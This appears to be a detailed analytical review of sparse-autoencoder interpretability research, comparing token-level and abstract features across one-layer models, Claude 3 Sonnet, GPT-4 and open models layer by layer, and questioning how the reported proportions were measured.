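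*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports similar features in somewhat larger models. One fires on apostrophes, another on the apostrophe in "I'll" and "they'll", and a third on the apostrophe in "don't" and "won't". These examples show that such features aren't peculiar to one-layer models, but not how common they are, because the counting method behind the examples works only for features that fire on a small set of tokens.

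### Places, people and emotions

Some features in the one-layer dictionaries look more conceptual. Bricken and colleagues found features for Australia, Canada, Africa and Israel-Palestine, which predict places in those regions wherever a place name would be grammatical. They loosely compare these to "region neurons" that earlier researchers found in a model trained on images and text. All four features come from a larger dictionary than the main one, which has 4,096 features.

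Whether these features are abstract depends on what makes them fire, but the published description mostly covers what they predict. An Australia feature could fire on "in" whenever the surrounding text mentions Sydney or Canberra, which would make it a token-in-context feature for a topic. It could also fire on many different words in any passage about Australia, including passages that never name the country. No one has reported paraphrase or translation tests that would distinguish these cases.

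The parallels with the earlier neurons are weaker for people and emotions. The person features are tied to particular names, and Bricken and colleagues found nothing clearly like the earlier model's emotion neurons. This is only modest evidence that a one-layer model has no emotion features, because they noted resemblances to published findings and did not search systematically for emotions.

### Why a one-layer model should favor these features

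A one-layer model can learn which tokens tend to follow a given token, such as "the" after "of", without using its MLP, because the token's vector reaches the output directly through the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues found it strange that their smallest dictionaries had features that seemed to fire on every occurrence of one token, and they discussed this as a possible bug. They concluded that these dictionaries were too small to separate several token-in-context features.

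Attention adds a little more. A single attention head can largely handle combinations of one earlier token, the current token and the next one. The MLP can go further and detect several things at once, thanks to the ReLU. Suppose $a$ is 1 when the current token is "the" and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is 1 when attention has brought in evidence of mathematics from earlier words such as "theorem" and "proof". Then

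$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + c - 1)$$

is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 in every other case. That is a detector for "the" in mathematics. Adding more conditions gives a detector for a longer combination of tokens, and Bricken and colleagues suggest that context features are the extreme case, since they depend on evidence from many tokens. The real model spreads the work over many neurons. The direction of the Arabic feature, for instance, has a weight of at least 0.1 in size on 27 of them.

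The MLP is also the last step before the prediction. When feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, its effect on the logits is approximately

$$\Delta\,\text{logits} \approx f_i\, W \mathbf{d}_i$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix that combines the MLP's output weights with the model's final conversion to next-token scores. Every feature therefore raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, and the researchers can read off which. Bricken and colleagues call them "action features" for this reason. The DNA feature, for example, most strongly raises fragments such as "AGT" and "GCC".

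They checked these effects by intervening on the model. Setting the Arabic feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its maximum, it produced Arabic script instead of continuing the sequence as it normally would. In a broader test, Anthropic's model Claude used a feature's description to guess whether the feature promotes a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for features, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% by chance.

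Because generated tokens become the next input, the features can form chains. In the smallest dictionary, a feature that fires on "<" in HTML promotes tag names such as "div". A second feature fires on tag names and promotes the closing bracket, a third fires on the bracket and promotes spaces and line breaks, and a fourth fires on those and promotes a new "<". Together, the four features can keep generating simple HTML, although none represents the structure of a web page.

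The one-layer setup plausibly works against abstract features. In a deep model, a feature in a middle layer can be useful because later layers build on it, even if it doesn't favor any particular next word. In a one-layer model, a feature has to improve the next-word prediction directly. A feature for a concept with its own vocabulary can do that, which would explain the features for Australia and Canada. Anger or sadness affects word choice more diffusely, so it may not be worth representing when there are only 512 neurons. This explanation fits what Bricken and colleagues found, but they didn't test it.

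### One unit or two?

Bricken and colleagues hadn't expected to find so many features for "the". The German article "die" has nothing to do with the English verb, so it clearly makes sense to have a separate feature for each. But "the" means the same thing in physics and mathematics. It seems more natural for the model to have one direction for "the" and another for physics, and to activate both. Researchers call this a compositional code, and they call a separate unit for each pair of word and context a local code.

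Bricken hypothesizes that either the model uses a compositional code, which the SAE turns into a local one, or the model itself uses a code that is at least partly local, which the SAE recovers correctly. If the first hypothesis is right, some of the token-in-context features come from the method rather than from the shallow model. But the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet also had an L1 penalty, so the penalty alone wouldn't explain why the two sets of features differ.

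It is easy to see how the L1 penalty could create a local code. Suppose the model represents "the" in physics as $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{t} + \mathbf{c}$, where $\mathbf{t}$ stands for the word, $\mathbf{c}$ for the context, and the two have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE can rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ perfectly in two ways:

$$\mathbf{x} = 1\cdot\mathbf{t} + 1\cdot\mathbf{c} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbf{x} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

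A dictionary can represent a word in a context with two features, one for the word and one for the context, for a penalty of $2\lambda$, or with one combined feature, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. But combined features require a separate entry for every pair. For 100 common words in 50 contexts, that means 5,000 features instead of 150, so a large dictionary has more room for combined features than a small one.

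A different penalty might not remove the problem. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that newer SAEs that limit how many features can be active favor surface-level features because they learn to rebuild the model's state at individual tokens.

Bricken and colleagues nevertheless think the second hypothesis is probably true to some extent, because a local code allows sharper predictions. With a compositional code, the effects of "the" and the physics context on the logits simply add. Suppose an invented vocabulary has four words, "Lagrangian" (a physics noun), "kitchen" (another noun), "commutes" (a physics verb) and "quickly". Suppose also that "the" adds 2 to the logits of both nouns, and the physics context adds 2 to those of both physics words.

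| Next word | Compositional code: logit | Compositional code: probability | With a local feature: logit | With a local feature: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | 4 | 78% | 6 | 96% |
| kitchen | 2 | 10% | 2 | 2% |
| commutes | 2 | 10% | 2 | 2% |
| quickly | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0.2% |

The last two columns add a feature that fires only on "the" in physics and gives "Lagrangian" another 2. The compositional code could also reach 96%, but only by raising both effects from 2 to about 3.9. That would raise the probability of a noun after "the" in ordinary text from 88% to 98%, which is too high if 88% was right. A local feature lets the model be more confident in physics without changing its predictions elsewhere.

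In this example, a compositional code already makes "Lagrangian" by far the most likely next word, since adding logits multiplies the odds. A local code helps the model only where the combined effect of the word and the context is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

The direct evidence comes from the words that different "the" features promote. The general feature for mathematics promotes words such as "remainder" and "theorem". Narrower features promote "dataset" and "classifier" for machine learning, "quotient" and "subgroup" for abstract algebra and topology, and "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" for gravitation and field theory. These features clearly aren't duplicates, and Bricken and colleagues seem right to take the differences as a sign that the narrower features reflect real differences in the model's predictions. But a compositional code would produce much the same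 lists, because a direction for machine learning would promote "dataset" and "classifier" by itself, and a direction for "the" would promote nouns. Finding similar features in the second model doesn't rule out such a code either, since the researchers used the same kind of SAE on both models.

A better test would be whether the features' directions add up. If the model combines one direction for the word with another for the context, then changing the context should shift the direction in about the same way for every word:

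$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{the, physics}} - \mathbf{d}_{\text{the, algebra}} \approx \mathbf{d}_{\text{of, physics}} - \mathbf{d}_{\text{of, algebra}}$$

The same comparison would work for the features' effects on the logits. A large mismatch would favor a local code, and a close match would mean that a few word and context directions could replace hundreds of separate features. Bricken and colleagues say the features might be described as a family with two coordinates, one for the token and one for the context, but they don't report testing this.

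## What the middle-layer dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet contained

Bricken and colleagues found no clear emotion feature in their one-layer model. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a sadness feature that fires on passages about people crying, mourning or being "drenched in sorrow". They also describe features for inner conflict, sarcastic praise, bugs in computer code and people biding their time. In a public summary of the study, Anthropic called the one-layer features "rather superficial" by comparison.

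In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the features in the 1-million-feature middle-layer dictionary never fired, compared with 35% in the 4-million-feature one and 65% in the 34-million-feature one. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million features that did fire.

### The Golden Gate Bridge and brain sciences

The best-known feature, from the largest dictionary, fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. All five example passages that Templeton and colleagues print contain the bridge's name. On that evidence alone, the feature could be detecting only the spelling of a name, like the "Manhattan" feature imagined earlier.

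To measure specificity, the researchers took about 1,000 activations of the feature and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well its description fitted the text at each one. The scale ran from 0 (irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature). Strong activations all fitted the description well. Some weaker ones occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. This test can't distinguish an abstract feature from a token feature, because a feature for the word "bridge" would also get the top score if its description was "the word 'bridge'".

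Tests in other languages are more informative. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. The feature fired strongly on all six sentences and had the highest average activation of any feature on each. The Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese names translate "golden gate" instead of copying its sound, so the feature can't depend on spelling or pronunciation. They don't report results for unrelated sentences in those languages, but a feature for non-English text in general would be unlikely to have English references to the bridge among its strongest activations.

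The feature also responds to a photograph of the bridge. Some features fire strongly on pictures of almost anything, so the researchers removed those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature then ranked first, followed by two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

This result is striking because the SAE was trained only on text. Sonnet also accepts images and turns them into vectors that pass through the same residual stream, but the SAE's training data included none of those vectors, so it could not have learned from them that the picture and the name belong together. Sonnet itself most likely represents the two with similar directions. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the largest dictionary has millions of live features that could have come first.

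The brain-sciences feature, also from the largest dictionary, went through the same specificity test with similar results. It fires on discussions of neuroscience books and courses, and also on cognitive science, psychology and related philosophy. The printed passages include a question about whether to study neuroscience to learn about cognition and a recommendation for a book on consciousness. Their wording varies, so the feature isn't tied to one word, but a context feature for English writing about the brain could fire on the same passages. The feature also fires on relevant images, which is evidence against that explanation. The researchers report no test in other languages.

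Sonnet's features for people and countries seem broader than those in the one-layer model, where person features were tied to particular names. Templeton and colleagues write that many of Sonnet's country features fire on descriptions of a country as well as its name. One excerpt for an Amelia Earhart feature describes her disappearance in 1937 without naming her.

For all these features, the researchers measured specificity much better than sensitivity. They found it hard to generate unbiased samples of text about a concept, and a feature may represent something narrower than its description, in which case it should stay inactive on some of that text. We therefore know that strong activations of the bridge feature nearly always involve the bridge, but not how often text about the bridge fails to activate the feature.

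### Bugs, addition and security holes

Computer code allows sharper tests because it is either right or wrong. Templeton and colleagues looked for code features and found one, in the smallest dictionary, that fires on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in a short Python program. It also fires on the same mistake in C and Scheme, two languages with quite different syntax. It doesn't fire on "turn rihgt" in walking directions, so it doesn't detect that string or typos in general.

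The feature also fires on errors other than typos in code, including division by zero, a request to repeat a message −1 times, and the false claim that 1 equals 2. These errors have almost no characters in common, so together they serve as a small paraphrase test. The researchers chose the examples by hand and didn't count how many errors the feature misses. They suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

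When the researchers set the feature to three times its highest observed value while Sonnet was reading correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on the faulty program, Sonnet gave the answer the program would have produced without the typo. The feature's direction therefore affects the model's output in a way that fits the feature's description.

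Another feature in the same dictionary fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fires on "bar" if the code defines "bar" as a function that adds its two inputs, but not if the function multiplies them. If "bar" only calls a second function, the feature fires only if the second function adds. The token is identical in every case and the surrounding code is nearly so, so the feature must depend on what the function does.

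The unsafe-code feature, again from the smallest dictionary, covers both concrete and abstract cases. It fires on programs with security vulnerabilities, general discussions of them, and images of people bypassing security measures. When the feature was set to five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security bug. A related feature for software backdoors, from the largest dictionary, fires on images of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a concealed USB drive. Those aren't backdoors in the usual sense, so the feature may represent something broader, such as covert access.

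| Feature | Dictionary | Test of specificity | Other languages | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 34 million | Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations | Top feature on Wikipedia sentences in six languages | Top feature on a photograph, after filtering |
| Brain sciences | 34 million | Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations | None reported | Fires on relevant images |
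| Code errors | 1 million | Hand-written examples, including an English typo | Python, C and Scheme | None reported |
| Unsafe code | 1 million | No score reported | None reported | Fires on people bypassing security measures |

Templeton and colleagues collected the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, and don't say how many features they tried on images without success. The results show that some features carry over from text to images, but can't be used to estimate what fraction do.

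The two most clearly tested code features, one for errors and one for addition, come from the smallest of the three dictionaries. Finding abstract features in Sonnet evidently didn't require a dictionary with 34 million entries, although even the smallest is far larger than any from 2023.

### How the researchers found these features

Templeton and colleagues had too many features to inspect them all, so they searched for interesting ones. They chose the features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure because these were easy to interpret and therefore easy to score. They state that these four are not representative. They found the person, country and code-syntax features by manual inspection.

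The researchers mainly searched for features by giving Sonnet a prompt about a concept and looking at which features fired most strongly, using machine-written labels to see quickly what each one stood for. The top features often related to syntax, punctuation or specific words in the prompt. To filter those out, the researchers used several prompts about the same concept and kept only the features active on all of them. They often also dropped features that fired on contrasting prompts.

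This is a sensible way to find abstract features, but it doesn't show how common they are relative to token features. Suppose five prompts describe acts of betrayal in different words, and only one uses the word "betrayed". The search would discard a feature for that word because it fires on only one prompt, and keep a feature for the idea of betrayal because it fires on all five. It would therefore return mostly abstract features even if token features outnumbered them a hundred to one.

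The researchers also looked at features whose directions were close to a known feature's, and ranked features by their estimated effect on the model's choice between two next words. To find the unsafe-code feature, they trained a simple classifier to tell secure programs from vulnerable ones using the features' activations. An appendix lists about 90 more features related to safety, with short descriptions that Claude mostly wrote. Such descriptions can mislead, as the "Stark" feature from a randomized network showed.

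Templeton and colleagues drew random samples to compare features with neurons. In one test, Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used the explanations to predict activations on new text. In another, it rated random features and neurons on the same scale from 0 to 3. The features did significantly better in both tests. The researchers chart the scores but give no averages in the text. They also inspected 50 features and 50 neurons by hand and found the neurons much harder to interpret, because they typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

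These samples are good evidence that the displayed features aren't the only interpretable ones. They don't show whether the features are abstract, because token features can score just as well on interpretability and the researchers didn't sort the samples by kind.

### Token-like features in the same dictionaries

Several features in the study would fit among those from the one-layer model. For example, the list of safety-related features includes one for the word "vulnerability" in the context of computer security. If that description is right, it is a token-in-context feature. It comes from the same dictionary as the unsafe-code feature.

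Token-like features also appear among the most active features on a piece of text. One of the researchers' prompts is 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels'. Leaving aside features that respond to the start of the text, the most active feature represents wanting time alone. Of the next two, one fires on "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and the other fires on the word "alone". A feature for sadness has one of the two largest effects on whether the model continues with "sad" or "happy", but it isn't among the three most active.

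A harder prompt asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for the Los Angeles Lakers and for California are among the five with the largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento", but rank only 70th and 97th by activation. A list of the most active features would therefore give a very different impression of the dictionary from a list of the most influential ones. Templeton and colleagues describe the first example as a contrast between more and less abstract features, and call this one somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, even the most influential features mainly represented the input or the output.

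The five most active features on the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", in the largest dictionary, show how gradual the differences can be. The first is the bridge feature. The others fire on

- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases containing "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, including German ones
- the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu

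The feature for phrases containing "Golden Gate" depends on wording, as many one-layer features do. The feature for "bridge" in several languages is abstract under the definition used here because it responds to the same meaning in different languages, even though the concept is simple.

Some of Sonnet's code features also depend on surface form. Templeton and colleagues found features for elements of Python syntax that also activate on similar languages such as Java, but not on more distant ones such as Haskell. They expected more abstract features to activate on more programming languages, but had found only one concrete example, the code-error feature.

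Lists of active features don't show the proportions either, because they favor features that fire often. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 token features that each fire on one token in a thousand, and 999,000 abstract features that each fire on one token in a million. An average token would activate about one feature of each kind, so token features would make up about half of the active features but only 0.1% of the dictionary. A claim that one kind of feature "dominates" could refer to its share of the active features or its share of the dictionary.

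### The GPT-4 dictionary

OpenAI published a similar study two weeks after Anthropic's. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4. They chose a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, which they expected to be rich in features but not yet specialized for predicting the next token. The dictionary was a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, and they trained it on 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its features were dead by the same 10-million-token test.

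The features they describe partly resemble Sonnet's. In GPT-4, they tended to find complex features, including some that fire on the same concept in several languages and some for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. In GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, their examples include a feature for a token that breaks a repeating pattern and one for text inside quotation marks. Two companies found multilingual features using different models, layers and SAE designs, so such features are unlikely to be a quirk of Anthropic's setup.

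But Gao and colleagues found these features while browsing, and they say that typical features "are not of particular interest". They publish no translation test or count for GPT-4. They report that a large fraction of the features' randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, don't yet fit a single meaning well enough. Strong activations usually fit better, so a feature can seem to represent one concept in its strongest examples but much less clearly in the rest.

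OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a public summary of the study, shows a feature for things, especially people, being flawed. Its five example passages vary well in wording, and include mentions of software with "warts", churches that aren't free from corruption, and an imperfect Earth. But one passage praises something for its perfection, so the feature may respond to the whole subject of perfection and its absence. All five are in English. The summary also says that many features fire with no clear pattern, or fire on text unrelated to the concept they usually seem to represent.

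Gao and colleagues calculated the effective number of tokens on which each feature fires. This is $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the token entropy defined earlier, but calculated from the feature's average squared activation on each token. A feature that responds equally to four tokens has a value of 4. If one token accounts for 97% of the total and three others for 1% each, the value is about 1.2. About a quarter of the features formed a group whose values were all below 100, while values in the other group sometimes reached 1,000. That proportion might be mistaken for the share of token features.

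A feature that fires on dozens of tokens, such as one for the letters of a script, can have a value below 100, so this result doesn't show that a quarter of GPT-4's features are token features. Like entropy, the measure can't distinguish token features from token-in-context features. Gao and colleagues also don't say whether this dictionary came from GPT-4 or GPT-2 Small.

The dictionary may understate how abstract GPT-4's representations are. The SAE processed only 64-token passages, which Gao and colleagues think may be too short for the model's most interesting behavior. A theme that takes several paragraphs to develop would have been unlikely to activate a feature. The reconstructions also lose a good deal of information. When the dictionary's output replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

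### The missing proportion

Neither Templeton and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues report what share of their features are token, context or abstract features. But a few clear cases are enough to establish that Sonnet's middle layer has abstract features, and the code-error and addition features pass tests that no token or context feature should pass.

However, a few clear examples are compatible with almost any proportion of abstract features. If only one in 10,000 of the live features in the largest dictionary were abstract, there would still be more than 1,000 of them, far more than the study describes. Most of the dictionary could also be abstract. Anthropic's public summary goes further than this evidence supports. It lists features for cities, people, chemical elements, scientific fields and programming syntax, then describes "these features" as multimodal and multilingual, but the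 study shows the six-language check for only one feature. The study's abstract makes the same unqualified claim, although its introduction limits it to "many" features.

A rough estimate of the share of abstract features wouldn't have taken much work. If someone had sorted the 100 randomly chosen features by kind and found 40 abstract ones, the true share would probably have been between 30% and 50%. Outsiders could identify many of GPT-4's token features from the passages in the dictionary browser that OpenAI put online. But to confirm that a feature is abstract, they would need to run translated or rewritten passages through GPT-4 and the SAE, which they can't do because OpenAI released SAEs only for its open models.

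## The effect of the layer within one model

Templeton and colleagues had good reason to expect abstract features in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. Yun and colleagues had reported in 2021 that the shallow layers of a transformer capture low-level features and the deeper layers high-level patterns, according to *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025). If that is right, dictionaries trained on different layers of the same model should look different, and some of the contrast between the 2023 and 2024 studies may come from which layer the researchers studied. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this on Sonnet, but they can check it on several open models that have a dictionary for every layer.

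### From tokens to a prediction

Suppose a passage ends with "we walked across the Golden Gate Bridge in San" and the model has to predict the next token. Before the first layer, the vector at "San" represents only that token and its position. In the first few layers, attention mostly brings in information from the tokens just before, so the model can treat the pieces of a word or name as a unit. In the middle layers, the vector takes in more of the passage and can represent facts that aren't in the text, such as the bridge being in California. The last layers turn this information into a high score for "Francisco".

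Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, divided this process into four stages after experiments with GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models. The first two are detokenization, which joins neighboring tokens, and feature engineering, which builds meanings. They split the final conversion into prediction ensembling, where many neurons together raise the scores of plausible next tokens, and residual sharpening, where the last layers remove features that are no longer needed and adjust the model's confidence.

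Lad and colleagues deleted one layer at a time, or swapped two neighboring layers, and the models usually kept between 72% and 95% of their prediction accuracy. The first layer was the main exception. Without it, the models spread their predictions over a very wide range of tokens, and Lad and colleagues conclude that this layer is an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. Attention heads in the early layers also put more of their attention on the previous five tokens than heads in later layers did. One head in layer 2 of a Pythia model moved information from the earlier pieces of a four-token word to its last piece.

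To see when a prediction forms, the researchers used the "logit lens", which applies the model's final conversion step to the residual stream after every layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{r}_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, "norm" is the model's final rescaling, $W_U$ is the matrix that produces a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Over the first half of the models' layers, $p_\ell$ hardly moved toward the final prediction. It began to move quickly around the midpoint, where neurons that strongly raise the scores of particular tokens also became common. These neurons were most common about 85% of the way through, but neurons that lower scores outnumbered them in the last few layers.

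Feature engineering has the weakest support of the four stages. Lad and colleagues mainly show that the first half of a model is not yet predicting. Their evidence for what it does instead comes from other people's work, such as studies in which classifiers got steadily better at reading places and dates from the activations. They also warn that the stages overlap and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

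Later work broadly supports this picture but adds complications. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that attention often mixes information across tokens most in the early layers, but that Llama models can also mix heavily in the middle layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that early layers make rough predictions, ranking common tokens highest because they lack context, and that later layers revise these guesses heavily. Predictions of function words often settle early, while content words and recalled facts need later layers.

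The clearest support for the idea that the middle layers play a special role comes from an artificial language. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes a transformer trained on text whose hidden structure the researchers had designed. The middle layers represented the deepest level of that structure, and the second half of the network refined the prediction. Unlike with English, the researchers knew exactly what structure there was to find, but the result may depend on how they built the language.

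### Tracking features between layers

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared dictionaries for all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, each with 24,576 features. They ran the model on 10 million tokens and calculated the correlation between each feature's activations and those of every feature in the next layer. They counted a feature as passed through if its highest correlation was at least 0.95. More than half of the features had no such match, including 80% of those in the later layers.

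Some of this turnover may come from the dictionaries rather than the model. If the next layer's SAE split a feature into two narrower ones, the original would count as gone even if the model still represented the same thing. Balcells and colleagues looked for the lost features in the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE did not reconstruct. They found no sign of the features there, and suggest that the features may have split or merged.

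One feature that did persist from layer 0 to layer 5 again shows that labels can mislead. GPT-3.5 described it as "terms related to panic and anxiety" in layer 0, as instances of the word "panic" in layer 2, and as words about urgency or crisis in layer 4, although each version correlated at 0.96 or more with the next. These SAEs work on the residual stream as it enters each layer, so a layer-0 feature can respond only to the token and its position. It may fire on a few related words, but it can't respond to a passage about panic that doesn't use them.

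Other features combine earlier ones. To find them, Balcells and colleagues used a measure they call necessity:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which both features fire}}{\text{number of tokens on which the later feature fires}}$$

A layer-2 feature for Estonia behaves like a logical AND of two layer-1 features, one for places in the Baltic region and one for a mixed set of names that includes Estonia. Its necessity with each is at least 0.999. A layer-1 feature for "Life" behaves like an OR, because it fires whenever either of two layer-0 features does. Judging by their labels, one of these probably responds to "Life" as a separate word and the other to the different token that ends "MetLife" and "Half-Life". If so, this is a small example of the early layers merging several tokens into one word.

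Some features become more specialized in later layers, which is the pattern most relevant to the comparison with the one-layer model. A layer-2 feature fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and scientific data, while a related layer-4 feature specializes in court evidence. A layer-5 feature fires on "special" in several contexts, while a layer-7 feature fires on "Special" in the titles of law-enforcement officials. In this report's terms, token features give way to token-in-context features as the model gathers context. These are selected examples, though, and the links between the features are correlations, which only weakly predicted the effect of deleting the earlier feature.

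### Counting single-token features by layer

Cho and colleagues counted features on a much larger scale. Their 3.9 million features come from six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters and three families of SAE: Gemma Scope (grouped with the SAEs for GPT-2 Small), Llama Scope, and a community-made set of BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of the TopK design. In GPT-2 Small, 331 of the 364 single-token features (91%) are in layer 0. In Gemma-2-2B, the single-token features are spread over all 26 layers, with no more than 6% in any layer.

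Cho and colleagues counted features differently in GPT-2 Small and the Gemma models, so this apparent difference between the models may come from the method. For GPT-2 Small they applied the rule described earlier, based on the gap ratio, purity and complete words. For the Gemma models they compared each feature's direction with the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, without considering what makes the feature fire. They took the 20 closest tokens and calculated the gap ratio from the top two similarities. A feature passed if its gap was above the 99th percentile for its layer and its highest cosine similarity was above 0.2.

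At most 1% of a layer's features can pass such a test, whatever the layer or the dictionary's width, so a layer full of token features could get the same count as a layer with a few hundred. The table compares the counts with this limit.

| Model and SAEs | Method | Layer 0 | Highest count in a layer | Limit per layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Activations | 331 | 331 (layer 0) | None fixed | 364 |
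| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | Directions | 82 | 157 (layer 2) | 164 | 2,626 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | Directions | 260 | 322 (layer 6) | 328 | 4,574 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | Directions | 76 | 157 (layer 4) | 164 | 3,759 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | Directions | 280 | 328 (layer 1) | 328 | 2,872 |

Counts this close to a ceiling would look spread out in almost any model, so they can't be compared with the 91% in GPT-2 Small. The ceiling also undermines a comparison of SAE designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most designs scored between 0.92% and 0.99%, which Cho and colleagues take as a sign that the activation function hardly matters there. A dictionary four times as wide scored 1.00%, its maximum possible score.

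Counts well below the limit carry some information. With Gemma Scope, the count in Gemma-2-2B drops from 157 in layer 2 to 51 in layer 19, so fewer directions in the later layers lie close to a token's vector. The count then rises to 101 in the last layer. Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so a late feature whose direction is close to a token's vector may predict that token instead of firing on it. The BatchTopK counts for the same model are highest in layers 5 to 9, so the pattern depends partly on the dictionary.

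The GPT-2 result has a different problem, because the test evidently picks out a small, extreme group of features and misses most of those that ignore context. The layer-0 SAE, from the set that Balcells and colleagues used, works on the residual stream before any attention, so all 24,576 of its features can depend only on the token and its position. Yet only 331 pass the test. Gemma Scope's layer-0 SAE comes after the first layer's attention and MLP, so the two "layer 0" counts describe different stages of processing.

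The drop within GPT-2 Small is more solid. The count goes from 331 before the first layer to 17 after it, and no later layer has more than four. The method and the SAE design are the same throughout, so the drop probably reflects what the first layer does to the activations. About 87% of the feature directions in layer 0 also have no close match in layer 1, compared with 16% between layers 1 and 2. Both results fit Lad and colleagues' view that the first layer is an extension of the token vectors. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* presents the concentration in layer 0 as a general finding. That abstract seems to describe an earlier version of the study, and Cho and colleagues now call the concentration specific to GPT-2 Small.

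A better count would measure how much each feature depends on context. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) calculate what share of the influence on a feature's activation comes from each position in the text. The entropy of those shares is the feature's nonlocality. Every feature in GPT-2's layer-0 dictionary should score 0, because its activation depends only on the current token. In random pairs of one contextual and one token-level feature, the contextual one scored higher 73% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Unlike purity, nonlocality could separate token features from token-in-context features, which need evidence from earlier words. But it can't separate context features from abstract ones, because recognizing a context such as base64 also takes evidence from many tokens.

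### Size, width and deletion in the same study

Cho and colleagues also report that single-token features become rarer as models grow, from 1.48% in GPT-2 Small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. They calculate these percentages by dividing the number of single-token features in all layers by the number of features in one layer. For GPT-2 Small, that is 364 features from twelve layers divided by 24,576. The next table instead gives shares of the features in all layers and adds the direction-based counts.

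| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported percentage | 1.48% | 0.47% | 0.14% |
| Number of features this implies | 364 | About 77 | About 23 |
| Share of the features in all layers | 0.12% | 0.018% | 0.003% |
| Share by the direction-based method | Not reported | 0.62% | 0.55% |
| Expansion factor | 32 | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The correct denominator makes the decline steeper, but the direction-based method shows hardly any decline between the two Gemma models. That method's ceiling could hide a real decline, so the table doesn't establish whether there is one. Cho and colleagues' figures for layer 0 alone (1.35%, 0.50% and 0.01%) seem to mix the two methods. The 0.50% for Gemma-2-2B matches its direction-based count of 82, but the same method gives 0.46% for Gemma-2-9B.

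The models differ in dictionary width as well as size. In GPT-2 Small, the reported percentage rose from 0.8% at an expansion factor of 4 to 1.48% at 32, roughly in proportion to the 0.3 power of the width. If width were the only factor, 1.48% would fall to about 0.94% at Gemma-2-2B's expansion factor and 0.83% at Gemma-2-9B's. The reported figures are lower still, so width probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But three models are too few to separate the effect of size from those of the tokenizer, the training data and the point at which the SAE reads the residual stream.

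Even taken at face value, the trend wouldn't show that larger models have more abstract features. Cho and colleagues fit each category's share of the dictionary to a power of the number of parameters, $N^{\alpha}$, and get $\alpha = -0.51$ for single-token features and $-0.31$ for "concept" features, a category they never define. In a model ten times as large, the share of single-token features would fall to 31% of its original value and the share of concept features to 49%. Concept features would become more common relative to single-token ones, but both would become rarer in the dictionary. Cho and colleagues call the fit purely descriptive.

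Deleting single-token features from Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope lowered the token's score by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Early deletions disrupted subsequent layers far more than late deletions did. Across seven combinations of model and SAE family, the drop in score was significant in 178 of 208 layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the drop was largest in layer 1, contrary to the trend in the Gemma models.

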